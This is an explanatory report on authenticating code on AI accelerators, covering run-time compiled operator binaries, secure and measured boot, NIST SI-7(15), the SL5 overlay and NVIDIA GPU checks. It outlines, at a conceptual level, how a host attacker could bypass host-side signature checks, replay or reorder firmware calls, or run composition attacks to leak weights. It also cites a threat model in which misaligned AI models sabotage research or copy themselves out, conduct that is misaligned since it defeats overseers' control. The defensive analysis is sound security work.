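# Code authentication on AI accelerators, and how to comply when the hardware does not support it

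## What code runs on an AI accelerator, and what does it mean to authenticate it?

Code authentication means checking cryptographically that a program comes from an approved source and hasn't been altered since. *Code Authentication*, an entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, describes the usual form, in which an organisation decides whose certificates it recognises and verifies, before installing each component, that it was digitally signed with one of them. This is routine for phones, laptops and server firmware, but much less settled for AI accelerators. These are the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models, the best known being graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

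An accelerator sits in a server, the host, whose CPU and operating system send it code and data. While a model runs, its weights (the numbers that training produced) are in the accelerator's memory, and a malicious program with access to that memory could copy them. Partly for this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) proposes that only authorised, signed code should run on accelerators that can reach protected weights. What that would involve depends on what counts as code, since an accelerator relies on several kinds.

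### From a line of Python to the chip

Take a single matrix multiplication, the operation that fills most of a neural network's running time. In PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building neural networks, the programmer writes `torch.matmul(x, w)`. The tutorial Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026) follows that call on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. PyTorch passes it to an internal routine that depends on the shape of the data, and the routine hands the job to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's proprietary library for linear algebra. cuBLAS contains hundreds of variants of matrix multiplication and picks one by heuristics about the size of the matrices and the capacity of the chip. Each variant is an operator binary, a compiled program for one computation on the accelerator. (GPU programmers call it a kernel, which has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

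On that route, the operator binary can exist long before anyone runs the model. Many AI programs take another route, using a compiler to generate new operator binaries. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, does this for parts of a model that another component, TorchDynamo, has captured. PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor's CuteDSL backend* describes how the compiler handles a matrix multiplication. It collects candidates from several sources, including cuBLAS, then compiles them, times them on the chip and keeps the fastest. The candidates differ in, for example, how they cut the matrices into tiles. One source, NVIDIA's CuteDSL, can offer hundreds of candidates for one multiplication, which an analytical model cuts to five by default before the timing starts. PyTorch caches the fastest candidate, but it compiles again if the program later calls the compiled code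 with a different matrix shape, data type or device.

Selecting binaries by timing makes it harder to approve code in advance, because timings are noisy. When Hugging Face ran one operator binary repeatedly on identical data, most runs took about 580 microseconds, but the mean of five runs was 1,084 microseconds. The variation probably came from clock speeds, heat and power management. The same source code may therefore result in different binaries on two servers, or on one server on two different days.

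The driver, the manufacturer's software on the host that operates the GPU, contains a second compiler. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that GPU code is compiled in two stages. A compiler first turns the source into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised GPU, and an assembler then turns the PTX into a binary for a real one. Such a binary does not run on a new generation of chips. For example, code for version 8.6 of NVIDIA's hardware runs on version 8.9 but not on 9.0, the version of the H100. Software vendors can therefore ship PTX alongside the binaries, and the driver finishes the compilation on the customer's machine when the program starts or first uses the code. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, the driver caches the result and discards the cache at every driver upgrade. NVIDIA's *nvFatbin* documents how a program can also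 build a package of GPU code in memory and load it directly, so the code need never exist as a file.

These are all cases of run-time compilation, in which the machine code is generated only when the program runs, on the machine that runs it. A check at installation cannot cover this code because it does not exist yet. A signature on PTX covers only the PTX, not the machine code the driver generates from it.

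*Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) reconstructs how the host starts the binary once it is in place. The part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the user's own program writes commands into a buffer and adds the buffer's address and length to a queue. It then writes to a GPU register called the "doorbell" to signal new work. The GPU fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to its compute or copy engines. The operating-system kernel sets up the memory mapping beforehand but takes no part in individual launches. This saves time, but an ordinary security check in the kernel would miss the launches. To catch them, Yan and colleagues had to modify NVIDIA's kernel driver and set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell.

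The firmware underneath is the accelerator's built-in control software. On NVIDIA's H100, it runs on its own small processors, separate from the units that multiply matrices. The chip's main firmware images normally arrive bundled with the driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues.

| Layer | Who writes it | When it changes | Produced at run time? |
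|---|---|---|---|
| Model program | The AI developer | With every edit | No |
| Framework (PyTorch) | An open-source project | With each release | No |
| Vendor library (cuBLAS) | NVIDIA | With each release | Mostly no |
| Generated operator binary | TorchInductor, from the developer's program | With a new shape, data type or device | Yes |
| Driver | NVIDIA | With each release | No, but it contains a compiler |
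| Launch command | The driver | With every piece of work sent to the GPU | Yes |
| Firmware | NVIDIA | Usually with a driver release | No |

The framework, the vendor library, the driver and the firmware arrive as finished releases, so their publishers have time to sign them. The operator binaries, which compute with the weights, may be minutes old and have no human author.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

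A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a NIST report on server platforms, calls the hash of a program or configuration file a measurement. Checking a file means comparing its hash with the correct one, which has to come from a reliable source.

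In a digital signature scheme, the signer has a private signing key *sk*, which stays secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. To sign a program *m*, the signer computes its hash *H(m)* and then the signature *s = Sign(sk, H(m))*. The checker hashes the program again and tests whether *Verify(pk, H(m), s)* holds. The test fails if someone has altered the program or signed it with a different key.

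The mathematics is reliable, but the scheme also needs the private key to stay private and the checker to hold the right public key, which depend on organisation and hardware. *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre equipment, recommends keeping the most important private key offline and using it only to sign a list of lesser keys, which are used for routine firmware signing. If a lesser key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke it without replacing the chip.

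### Refusing to run code, and reporting what ran

Secure boot uses signatures to check firmware as a device starts. In the Open Compute Project's basic design, fuses on the chip permanently store the hash of a public key. When the power comes on, code in read-only memory copies the firmware and its accompanying public key into memory inside the chip. This prevents an attacker from swapping the firmware in outside storage after it is checked but before it runs. The code then hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to verify the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That piece can then verify the next, and so on. The read-only code and the fuses are the root of trust, which everything else relies on and nothing else checks.

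The H100 follows this pattern. The host driver places the firmware images in unprotected memory. A security processor on the GPU copies in the first image, verifies NVIDIA's signature on it, and starts it. That image then verifies the next one.

Measured boot records which code runs but doesn't block any of it. Each boot stage hashes the next before handing over control and stores the hash where later software cannot change it undetected. The CHIPS Alliance publishes an open-source design for this called Caliptra, a root of trust that sits inside a larger chip. The chip must record in Caliptra the code and configuration that it boots. Gu and colleagues describe how the H100 also uses measurements of its firmware, combined with a secret in its fuses, to derive one of its keys, so that altered firmware would lead to a different key.

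That key signs the H100's attestation report, which makes the measurements useful to a remote verifier. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA, checks the signature on the report, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

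A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. In its confidential-computing mode, the H100 blocks the host from accessing a region of its memory and exchanges data with a protected virtual machine on the CPU in encrypted form (with some gaps, which Gu and colleagues document). Isolation does not check whether the code inside is authorized to run, so a TEE would shield a malicious operator binary as well as a legitimate one.

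Some of these mechanisms can refuse to run code, while others only report what ran. According to the Open Compute Project, secure boot checks code before it executes, whereas measured boot leaves a verifier to decide whether to trust the code, normally after it has run. That may be too late to prevent theft of model weights, since one run can be enough to copy them.

Attestation reports can also be used to withhold data from a machine that runs unapproved code. Bartock and colleagues describe a system that releases encryption keys to a workload only after the platform has proved to be in an approved state. If the model weights arrive encrypted, a machine with the wrong firmware can't get the key to decrypt them. But the scheme covers only the code measured for the report, so it doesn't cover an operator binary that TorchInductor generates ten minutes after the attestation.

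### Five questions to ask of any check

"The accelerator verifies signatures" can be a true statement about a product and still mean little. Five questions make it definite.

1. Which code does the check cover: firmware, driver, libraries, operator binaries, launch commands?
2. When does it happen: at installation, when a file arrives on the machine; at load, when a binary enters the accelerator's memory; or at launch, each time it runs?
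3. Which component performs it?
4. Against whose key?
5. Against which attacker is it meant to hold?

When an H100 starts up, a processor on the GPU authenticates the firmware using NVIDIA's key. This check is meant to stop an attacker who may control the whole host, but not one who opens the chip package to probe it. When a server installs a PyTorch package, software on the host can verify the publisher's signature to detect whether an attacker tampered with the download. Both are code authentication in the ordinary sense, but neither checks an operator binary that a compiler writes later.

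A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for guarding cryptographic keys, can also run programs that its customers write. According to Entrust's *CodeSafe 5 Application Authentication*, any operator with access to the programming interface could load code on older models, and signatures controlled only which other keys the code could use. In the newer system, each program is cryptographically linked to a developer with a real-world identity, and each module's administrator chooses which developers' programs may run there. A device can therefore authenticate its users' programs as well as its maker's firmware. It is harder to say whether this approach suits accelerators, which constantly receive new binaries.

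### Why it matters which component checks

Suppose a program on the host verifies the signature of every operator binary before sending it to the GPU. An attacker with full control of the host can get around this check in at least three ways. They can patch the program so that it approves everything, let it approve a legitimate binary and then replace the bytes, or bypass it by writing commands into the buffer and ringing the doorbell directly. Yan and colleagues used the last method for their measurements, bypassing NVIDIA's CUDA software to program the GPU's copy engines themselves.

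If the accelerator does the check instead, with the public key (or its hash) in its fuses, the same attacker can still withhold binaries or crash the machine, but cannot get a forged binary to run without the private key. The H100's firmware check works this way, which is why the host's driver can safely deliver the images through unprotected memory. Checks on the host can still stop a tampered download, a careless colleague, or an intruder with limited rights, but they fail against an attacker who owns the machine they run on.

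Moving the check still leaves the problem of who signs the code. If TorchInductor compiles a new operator binary on the host and the accelerator accepts only signed binaries, the new one must be signed within moments. An attacker who controls the host can sign anything if the signing key is kept there. A separate service could hold the key instead, but it would have to decide whether to sign a binary that nobody has seen before, at the request of a machine that may be compromised.

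The obvious solution is to compile the code beforehand on a separate build machine and sign the result there. With PyTorch's AOTInductor tool, the developer exports the model, compiles it, and loads the finished artefact. The PyTorch Conference slides *Accelerating PyTorch Models With torch.compile's Cpp Wrapper Mode* (2026) contrast this workflow with compilation at the first call. Compiling beforehand is less flexible, because the best binary depends on the shape of the matrices, which varies with demand in a service that groups users' requests into batches. Support is also uneven, and PyTorch listed ahead-of-time compilation for the CuteDSL route as future work.

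### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these bytes, not that the program is harmless. A malicious insider with signing rights or a compromised build machine can produce valid signatures on malicious code. An automatic service that signs whatever the compiler emits would give little more assurance, because it would sign malicious code too.

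Authentication does not show that the program is free of bugs either. Old firmware with a known flaw keeps its valid signature forever, so the Open Compute Project requires devices to block older versions even when the signature is good, typically with a version counter that can only go up. Bugs also let attackers misuse approved code without changing it. Bartock and colleagues describe return-oriented programming, in which the attacker overwrites return addresses in memory so that the processor jumps between small fragments of code already present and executable. Together, the fragments do something the program was never written to do, even though each one would pass a signature check.

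A signature on a program does not specify when the program should run, how often, or after what. Gu and colleagues found a small example of this problem on the H100. The driver encrypts the contents of its calls to the GPU's firmware, and a tampered call would fail verification, but the pointers that manage the queue of calls are in memory that the host can change. An attacker on the host could therefore reorder, repeat or drop calls without altering any of them. Operator binaries are vulnerable to the same kind of abuse, called a composition attack, in which someone runs individually approved operations in an order or combination that leaks protected data.

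## What do security standards require?

The SL5 Standard's rule on code authentication is based on control SI-7(15) in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The control reads "Implement cryptographic mechanisms to authenticate the following software or firmware components prior to installation", followed by a blank that each organisation fills with the components it wants to cover. SI-7 is the general control on detecting unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information in the System and Information Integrity (SI) family. The number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds a requirement to the general control.

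An organisation has to meet an enhancement only if its baseline includes that enhancement. A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls for systems of a given sensitivity. NIST includes SI-7(15) in the High baseline, which is for systems whose compromise could do severe harm, but not in the Low or Moderate baselines.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, sets the scope of code authentication for its most sensitive systems. Cloudaware's *SI-7(15) Code Authentication (H)*, an undated copy of the FedRAMP High requirement, gives the scope as "to include all software and firmware inside the boundary". A copy of the Defense Department's cloud requirements on myctrl.tools has the same wording. The boundary encloses everything that a provider's authorisation covers.

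That scope may no longer apply. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, which reproduces NIST's catalogue as of May 2026, does not specify which components to authenticate and adds no guidance. It sorts controls into Classes B, C and D and lists SI-7(15) only under Class D, which seems to correspond to the old High baseline. If so, a cloud provider that once had to authenticate everything inside the boundary can now choose what to authenticate.

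### Does "prior to installation" reach an operator binary?

An operator binary is software in the ordinary sense, and a GPU in an authorised data centre is normally inside the authorisation boundary. The older FedRAMP scope therefore covered operator binaries without naming them, but the timing is a problem.

The wording works well enough for the binaries in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix operations, because they are installed as part of a package. If the host verifies NVIDIA's signature on the package before installing it, the organisation has authenticated every binary inside.

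*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a December 2022 attack in which PyTorch acquired a malicious dependency named torchtriton. The malicious package had the same name as PyTorch's own package of Triton, a compiler that generates operator binaries for the GPU, and took its place. A host that accepted only packages with an approved signature could have rejected the malicious one.

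Nobody installs the code that a genuine compiler such as TorchInductor generates at run time; the driver loads it into the accelerator. SI-7(12), in the same catalogue, requires an organisation to verify the integrity of user-installed software "prior to execution", so the catalogue's writers evidently distinguished between installing a program and running it. That makes it hard to read "installation" in SI-7(15) as covering both. If loading did count as installation, every new binary would need a signature before it loaded.

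Authenticating the compiler is not enough, because the compiler only partly determines the binary. The binary also depends on the model program and the matrix shapes that the compiler receives, and a genuine compiler will compile malicious source code. An attacker who controls the host can also alter the binary between compilation and loading.

On the most natural reading, which is also the least demanding, SI-7(15) applies to the framework, the compiler, the vendor's libraries, the driver and any PTX (NVIDIA's intermediate assembly language) that comes with them, but not to the machine code they later generate. An organisation may name any component in the control's blank, including run-time binaries, but it would then have to decide what counts as installing one.

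Neither the control nor NIST's explanatory text specifies which component should verify the signatures, so a package manager on the host would be enough. They don't specify an attacker either, so an organisation can meet the control with a check that fails as soon as somebody takes over the host. myctrl.tools' *SI-7(15) Code Authentication* reproduces a looser version from NIST's supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161. Under that version, an enterprise should have mechanisms such as digital signatures in place, with no mention of installation.

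### What the SL5 overlay asks of firmware

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart) is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. It reprints NIST's text for each control, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The strictest rules apply in Weight Enclaves, the isolated network zones where systems may work directly on protected model weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internals take place there. The enclaves sit inside a larger SL5 network, which has no connection to the outside world.

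Two of the controls concern the accelerator's firmware. One of them, SI-7(9), requires an organisation to verify the integrity of the boot process on the components it names. For accelerators, the SL5 guidance combines secure boot with measured boot. It calls for hardware-based verification that begins at the chip's root of trust, and it requires the accelerator to store measurements of what it booted so that a remote party can check them later.

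SI-7(10) protects firmware. Under SL5, an accelerator must accept only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, even when an attacker has full access to the host. It must check the signature with keys that the manufacturer embedded in the hardware. Thiergart reasons that firmware implements the other protections, so anyone who can replace it can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths.

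Both requirements go beyond what a cloud provider has to do for FedRAMP. The current FedRAMP page includes neither SI-7(9) nor SI-7(10) in any of its classes. Thiergart notes that CNSSI 1253, the US rules for choosing controls on national security systems, calls for boot verification on all components "that support it", so chips without the function are exempt. The SL5 guidance for accelerators has no such exemption, so the requirement still applies to a chip that can't verify its firmware.

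### Permission to run

CM-7(5), from NIST's Configuration Management family, requires an organisation to list its authorised software, block all other software from running by default, and review the list at intervals. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests enforcing the list with signatures, checksums or hashes, and accepts verification either before execution or at system start-up.

The discussion also allows an organisation to authorise parts of a program separately, such as scripts, drivers and dynamic link libraries. Operator binaries would fit easily among these examples, though they aren't listed. An organisation could therefore use ordinary CM-7(5) to build a list of approved operator binaries. NIST doesn't require that much detail, and a single entry for "PyTorch" may satisfy the control.

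SL5 is stricter inside Weight Enclaves. All code must be tested and signed before deployment there, and the testing must be designed for an attacker with the resources of a state. SL5 also forbids interactive coding environments in the enclaves. The rest of the SL5 network is more permissive, because AI models may write and run their own research experiments there. Those experiments run with limited privileges on confined physical or virtual machines, where they can't reach the protected weights.

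This seems to rule out run-time compilation inside an enclave, although the standard never mentions compilers. A binary that TorchInductor generates during a training run has not been tested or signed before deployment. To follow the rule literally, a developer would have to compile the model outside the enclave for every matrix shape, data type and type of chip that the service will need, then bring in the signed binaries. The timing runs used to choose the fastest candidate would also have to happen outside, on the same model of accelerator but without the protected weights.

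For a service with a few fixed shapes, that is mostly extra work for the build team. It is a heavier burden for researchers who change the model several times a day, since every change would require new testing and signing.

### Two changes to SI-7(15)

NIST's SI-7(15) leaves a blank for the components it covers, which Thiergart fills with "All code executing on AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves, including operator binaries". The guidance also moves the check from installation to execution and assigns it to the accelerator instead of the organisation, which could use any tool under NIST's version.

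Under NIST's wording, the host verifies the cuBLAS package, and a matrix multiplication binary from it may then run for months without another check. An intruder who later takes over the host can change the binary on disk or in memory, or send the GPU a different one. Under SL5, the GPU would refuse to run the altered binary however it arrived, because the signature would no longer match.

Checking code just before execution and checking it on the accelerator would each achieve little without the other. If the host checked every binary just before execution, an attacker in control of the host could switch the check off. If the accelerator checked code only at installation, it would have little to check, because the host sends operator binaries to the chip as programs need them instead of storing them there permanently.

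The standard requires verification "before execution" but doesn't specify whether the accelerator should verify a binary once, when it enters the chip's memory, or again at every launch. A single check at loading adds much less overhead for a binary that runs thousands of times, but it is safe only if nobody can alter the binary afterwards. That depends on another SL5 control, SC-49, which requires the accelerator itself to block the host from memory regions that hold sensitive data. Without this isolation, an accelerator that checks signatures could still approve one program and run another.

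The SL5 text also doesn't specify whose key the accelerator should trust to sign code. For firmware, it should trust the manufacturer's key, but operator binaries come from several places. NVIDIA writes the ones in cuBLAS, while an AI company's own compiler generates others for its own models. Unless the company sends each of those to NVIDIA for a signature, the chip needs a way to accept the customer's key and to stop a compromised host from installing its own. The SL5 text covers the storage of identity and encryption keys on the accelerator in some detail, but gives no procedure for enrolling a customer's code-signing key.

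The SL5 version of SI-7(15) also applies only to code that runs on accelerators, which oddly leaves out the host's driver, framework and operating system. CM-7(5) covers them inside a Weight Enclave, where all code must be signed. Thiergart plans to build the complete overlay on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP High. The old FedRAMP scope would have covered everything inside the boundary. If FedRAMP now leaves that scope to the provider, a later draft of SL5 may have to specify it.

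### How binding is the guidance?

The overlay's scope fills the blank in NIST's sentence and so becomes part of the control. Its changes to the timing and the checker appear in the "supplemental guidance" underneath, and Thiergart describes the overlay as tailoring NIST's controls without replacing their base requirements. "Prior to installation" therefore still stands. A company looking for the easiest route could argue that it meets the control by authenticating all accelerator code before installation, with whatever component it prefers.

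The rest of the document makes it difficult to argue that a package manager on the host was meant to satisfy SI-7(15). Under its summary of machine security, only authorised, signed code executes on Weight Enclave accelerators. Control SA-4, on procurement, cites SI-7(15) and lists execution integrity verification among the hardware features that a purchase contract must specify, which would make little sense if the requirement was meant for host software.

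Control SR-5(2) is the one piece of evidence on the other side. It has the buyer test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and its examples include confirming that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, but not that it rejects unsigned operator binaries. The omission looks more like an oversight in an early draft than a deliberate exemption, but a buyer could run every test on the list and still not know whether the chip checks operator binaries.

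### Sequences, attestation and logs

The SL5 version of SI-7(15) requires more than a valid signature on every binary. The organisation must also make sure that a compromised host can't use approved workloads to extract confidential information, either directly or through a composition attack. Thiergart leaves the method to the organisation but gives two examples: having the firmware verify the sequence of tasks, and restricting workloads to verified fused kernels.

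SI-7(15) in the NIST catalogue covers where code came from. The SL5 guidance adds a claim about what the code can be made to do, which no signature can establish. Thiergart lists as an open question whether such mechanisms are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. An organisation could therefore sign all its code and verify it on the chip, and still have no accepted way to show that it complies with the SL5 guidance.

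The guidance ends with "continuous attestation verification with tamper-evident logging". Control IA-3 covers attestation in more detail and requires the accelerator to prove its identity, and that its firmware is authorised, to anyone about to send it sensitive data. In a tamper-evident log, any later change to an entry leaves a trace. Commonly, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes after it.

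The word "continuous" is hard to interpret. Boot measurements don't change until the next boot, so requesting them every minute would usually return the same results. Repeated reports can still reveal that somebody has restarted or replaced the device. They would cover operator binaries only if the accelerator measured each binary as it loaded and included the result. IA-3 doesn't require this, and SI-7(15) specifies neither an interval nor what to measure.

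### Against whom, and with what authority

The attacker that Thiergart assumes helps explain these demands. SL5 should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. Thiergart compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use state infrastructure and access that their institution has built up over decades. The listed methods of attack include insiders, supply chain tampering, physical intrusion and side channels (leaks through, for example, electromagnetic emissions).

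An attacker of that kind will eventually control a host, so the accelerator itself has to authenticate code. The attacker may also steal a signing key or recruit someone who holds one. SL5 addresses these threats with other controls, including staff vetting and dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models or the keys that protect them.

The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* lists several things worth protecting besides model weights: research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, inputs that could poison a model, and outputs that somebody could use to copy it. It classes compromised or misaligned AI models as a separate kind of insider threat, since they might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. The March draft contains no measures specifically against such models, although many of the defences against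 states would also apply to them.

The standard has no legal force, and it binds an AI company only if the company adopts it or signs a contract that requires it. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, with about 100 people in its technical track, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, but note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to.

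The March 2026 text is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. Thiergart and the task force updated a web edition on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number and the same 43 controls. Chip designers need requirements years before a product ships, and Thiergart urges companies to approach them before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory. Another of the draft's open questions is whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time.

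### Where the SL5 label comes from

The name comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It defined five security levels by the attacks that each should withstand: those by amateurs (SL1), professionals looking for easy targets (SL2), organised criminals and insiders (SL3), leading cyber institutions in their standard operations (SL4) and the same institutions in their top-priority operations (SL5). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the report, has since called for a national effort to reach the highest level. The levels define how strong a defence should be, and the task force's overlay is a separate attempt to list the controls that would achieve that strength.

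RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) also adapts controls from SP 800-53, but for a lower level. It uses 262 of them to counter 31 of the more feasible lines of attack, and RAND intends organisations to put them in place within six to 12 months. The SL5 draft has far fewer controls only because it is incomplete, so the timetables are a better guide to the difference between the levels. A company can't obtain a new chip design in 12 months, so a plan on that schedule has to work largely with the accelerators already on sale.

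Another RAND guide, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, recommends cryptographically protected enclaves for data during processing. Such enclaves isolate code without authenticating it.

### Standards that stop at the firmware

Most hardware standards cover the code that starts a device, but not the programs that users load afterwards. NIST's SP 800-193, the guidelines on platform firmware resiliency, is organised around protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them. An accelerator could meet every recommendation in it and still run any operator binary the host sent. SP 800-193 does cover restoring a device to working order after an attack, which SL5's controls on accelerator boot don't emphasise.

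The Open Compute Project's secure boot specification gives more exact instructions for the start-up check, but it also does not cover operator binaries. A chip that follows it would meet much of SL5's requirements under SI-7(9) and SI-7(10), but none of the additional requirements under SI-7(15).

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has written requirements for whole AI computing platforms in its specification TS 104 033. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), these include support for secure boot, isolation between users who share an accelerator, protected logs, decryption tied to particular hardware, and integrity checks that protect models and datasets from tampering. These measures help protect weights, but a platform could implement all of them and still accept an unsigned operator binary from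 a legitimate user.

### NIST's work on AI systems

Guo and Tomlinson's draft of July 2026 is the closest NIST has come to covering the same subject. It analyses threats to the computing environment of AI data centres, counts attacks on firmware among the most significant, and names GPUs among the components at risk. Its remedies include hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. It also warns that accelerators, their firmware and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring. The draft describes CUDA and PyTorch as parts of the software stack, but it does not discuss operator binaries or specify who should authenticate the code that CUDA and PyTorch produce.

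The draft doesn't set binding controls. It is meant to prepare for later guidelines, and public comments on it closed on 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centre security still lacks established standards.

They intend to build on NIST's overlay for high-performance computing, the large shared machines on which scientists run simulations and, increasingly, train AI models. That overlay, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), came out as a draft in May 2025. It starts from the moderate baseline, which doesn't include SI-7(15). Omitting that control is understandable for a research centre whose users compile their own programs every day, but it makes the overlay a weak starting point for a rule on signed operator binaries.

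NIST has also proposed overlays specifically for AI systems. An August 2025 concept paper divided them by how organisations use models, rather than by the hardware they run them on, with separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the December 2025 draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile discusses what AI changes about each of the broad outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. The profile can help a company decide that software integrity matters, but it isn't an SP 800-53 overlay and doesn't fill in the blank in SI-7(15).

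The table applies the five questions from the previous section to the main texts. "Open" means the text leaves the answer to the organisation or doesn't address it.

| Standard | Which code? | When? | Which component checks? | Whose key? | Against which attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SI-7(15) | Whatever the organisation lists | Before installation | Open | Any signer the organisation approves | Open |
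| SI-7(15) with the older FedRAMP High scope | All software and firmware inside the boundary | Before installation | Open | Any signer the organisation approves | Open |
| NIST SP 800-193 | Platform firmware; silent on operator binaries | At updates and start-up | The device's root of trust | An authorised firmware signer | Anyone trying to corrupt or destroy firmware |
| Open Compute Project secure boot | Device firmware; silent on operator binaries | At start-up | Read-only code on the device, then each verified stage | The manufacturer's | Someone who can alter stored firmware |
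| NIST draft on AI data centres | Firmware and boot software; silent on operator binaries | Before the software runs | A hardware root of trust | Open | Outsiders, insiders and supply-chain attackers |
| SL5, SI-7(9) and SI-7(10) | Accelerator firmware | At start-up | The accelerator | The manufacturer's | A top-priority state operation with full control of the host |
| SL5, CM-7(5) | All software in a Weight Enclave | Testing and signing before deployment; permission at execution | Open | Open | A top-priority state operation |
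| SL5, SI-7(15) | All code on Weight Enclave accelerators, including operator binaries | Before execution, whether at load or at each launch | The accelerator | Open | A top-priority state operation with full control of the host |

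## What does an NVIDIA data-centre GPU check, and what does it leave unchecked?

SL5 requires an accelerator to verify both its own firmware and the operator binaries that customers run on it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs verify their firmware with NVIDIA's key, without help from the CPU. Nothing in NVIDIA's white paper on the subject, or in the detailed outside study by Gu and colleagues, suggests that the GPUs verify a customer's signature on an operator binary. Their confidential-computing mode, which is easy to mistake for code authentication, encrypts data and code on the way to the GPU and rejects anything that changes in transit.

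### Start-up on Ampere

According to NVIDIA, its GPUs have authenticated their boot firmware since the Volta V100. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke firmware, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example electrically, to make it skip a check.

*FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation for an open-source NVIDIA driver, describes the check on Ampere, the generation of the A100. Its example is another Ampere chip, the GA102, so details may differ on the A100. FWSEC is a program in the same ROM as the GPU's video BIOS, and it carries its own 3,072-bit RSA signatures. After a reset, before the host loads its driver, FWSEC runs in a privileged mode called "heavy-secure", verifies the firmware for the GPU's other small processors, and loads it onto them. The driver then calls FWSEC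 again to restrict a region of memory to heavy-secure code.

The GPU's main control firmware has its own verification chain on Ampere. Code in the hardware's boot ROM verifies a loader, which verifies the control firmware and starts it. The driver has to extract several pieces and run the stages in the right order, but it doesn't determine whether a signature is valid.

### Start-up on Hopper and Blackwell

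The next two generations have a dedicated Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which replaces most of these stages. The Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and the study by Gu and colleagues together give the following sequence:

1. When the power comes on, the FSP starts from unchangeable ROM inside the GPU. It runs independently of the host's CPU and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. On boards with a separate security chip, that chip also authenticates the FSP's firmware.
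2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the first firmware image, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies in the image, verifies the signature and starts the image.
4. That image authenticates the main control firmware and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources.

Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver code that another security processor, SEC2, can also start the GSP on Blackwell. This makes little difference here because SEC2 is inside the GPU too.

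Because the driver supplies the public key, an attacker on the host could send a malicious image with their own key and a matching signature. The check is only sound if the FSP also compares the key with a value fixed in the chip, as in the Open Compute Project's design. The Linux documentation doesn't describe this step, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that a root of trust on the chip verifies the firmware and that only firmware signed by NVIDIA can run, so customers can't sign their own.

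If the signature is invalid, the FSP does not start the image, and the driver receives an error. The control firmware then never loads, so the GPU can't do any work. After a successful start, the hardware blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset.

This comes close to meeting SL5's SI-7(10), which requires an accelerator to reject unsigned firmware even when an attacker controls the host. SI-7(9), which covers verifying the boot process, also requires stored measurements that a remote party can check. NVIDIA introduced measured boot and attestation with Hopper, so an A100 would meet SI-7(10) but not SI-7(9).

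### Setting up a confidential session

Secure boot doesn't protect what the GPU does after it starts up. In normal operation, an administrator on the host can read and change most of the GPU's control registers and its memory over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. An attacker with the same rights could overwrite an operator binary after it has loaded.

Confidential computing is meant to close that route. It requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, either of which can isolate an entire virtual machine from the rest of the host. The customer's program and NVIDIA's driver run inside this confidential VM, and the host passes the GPU through to it.

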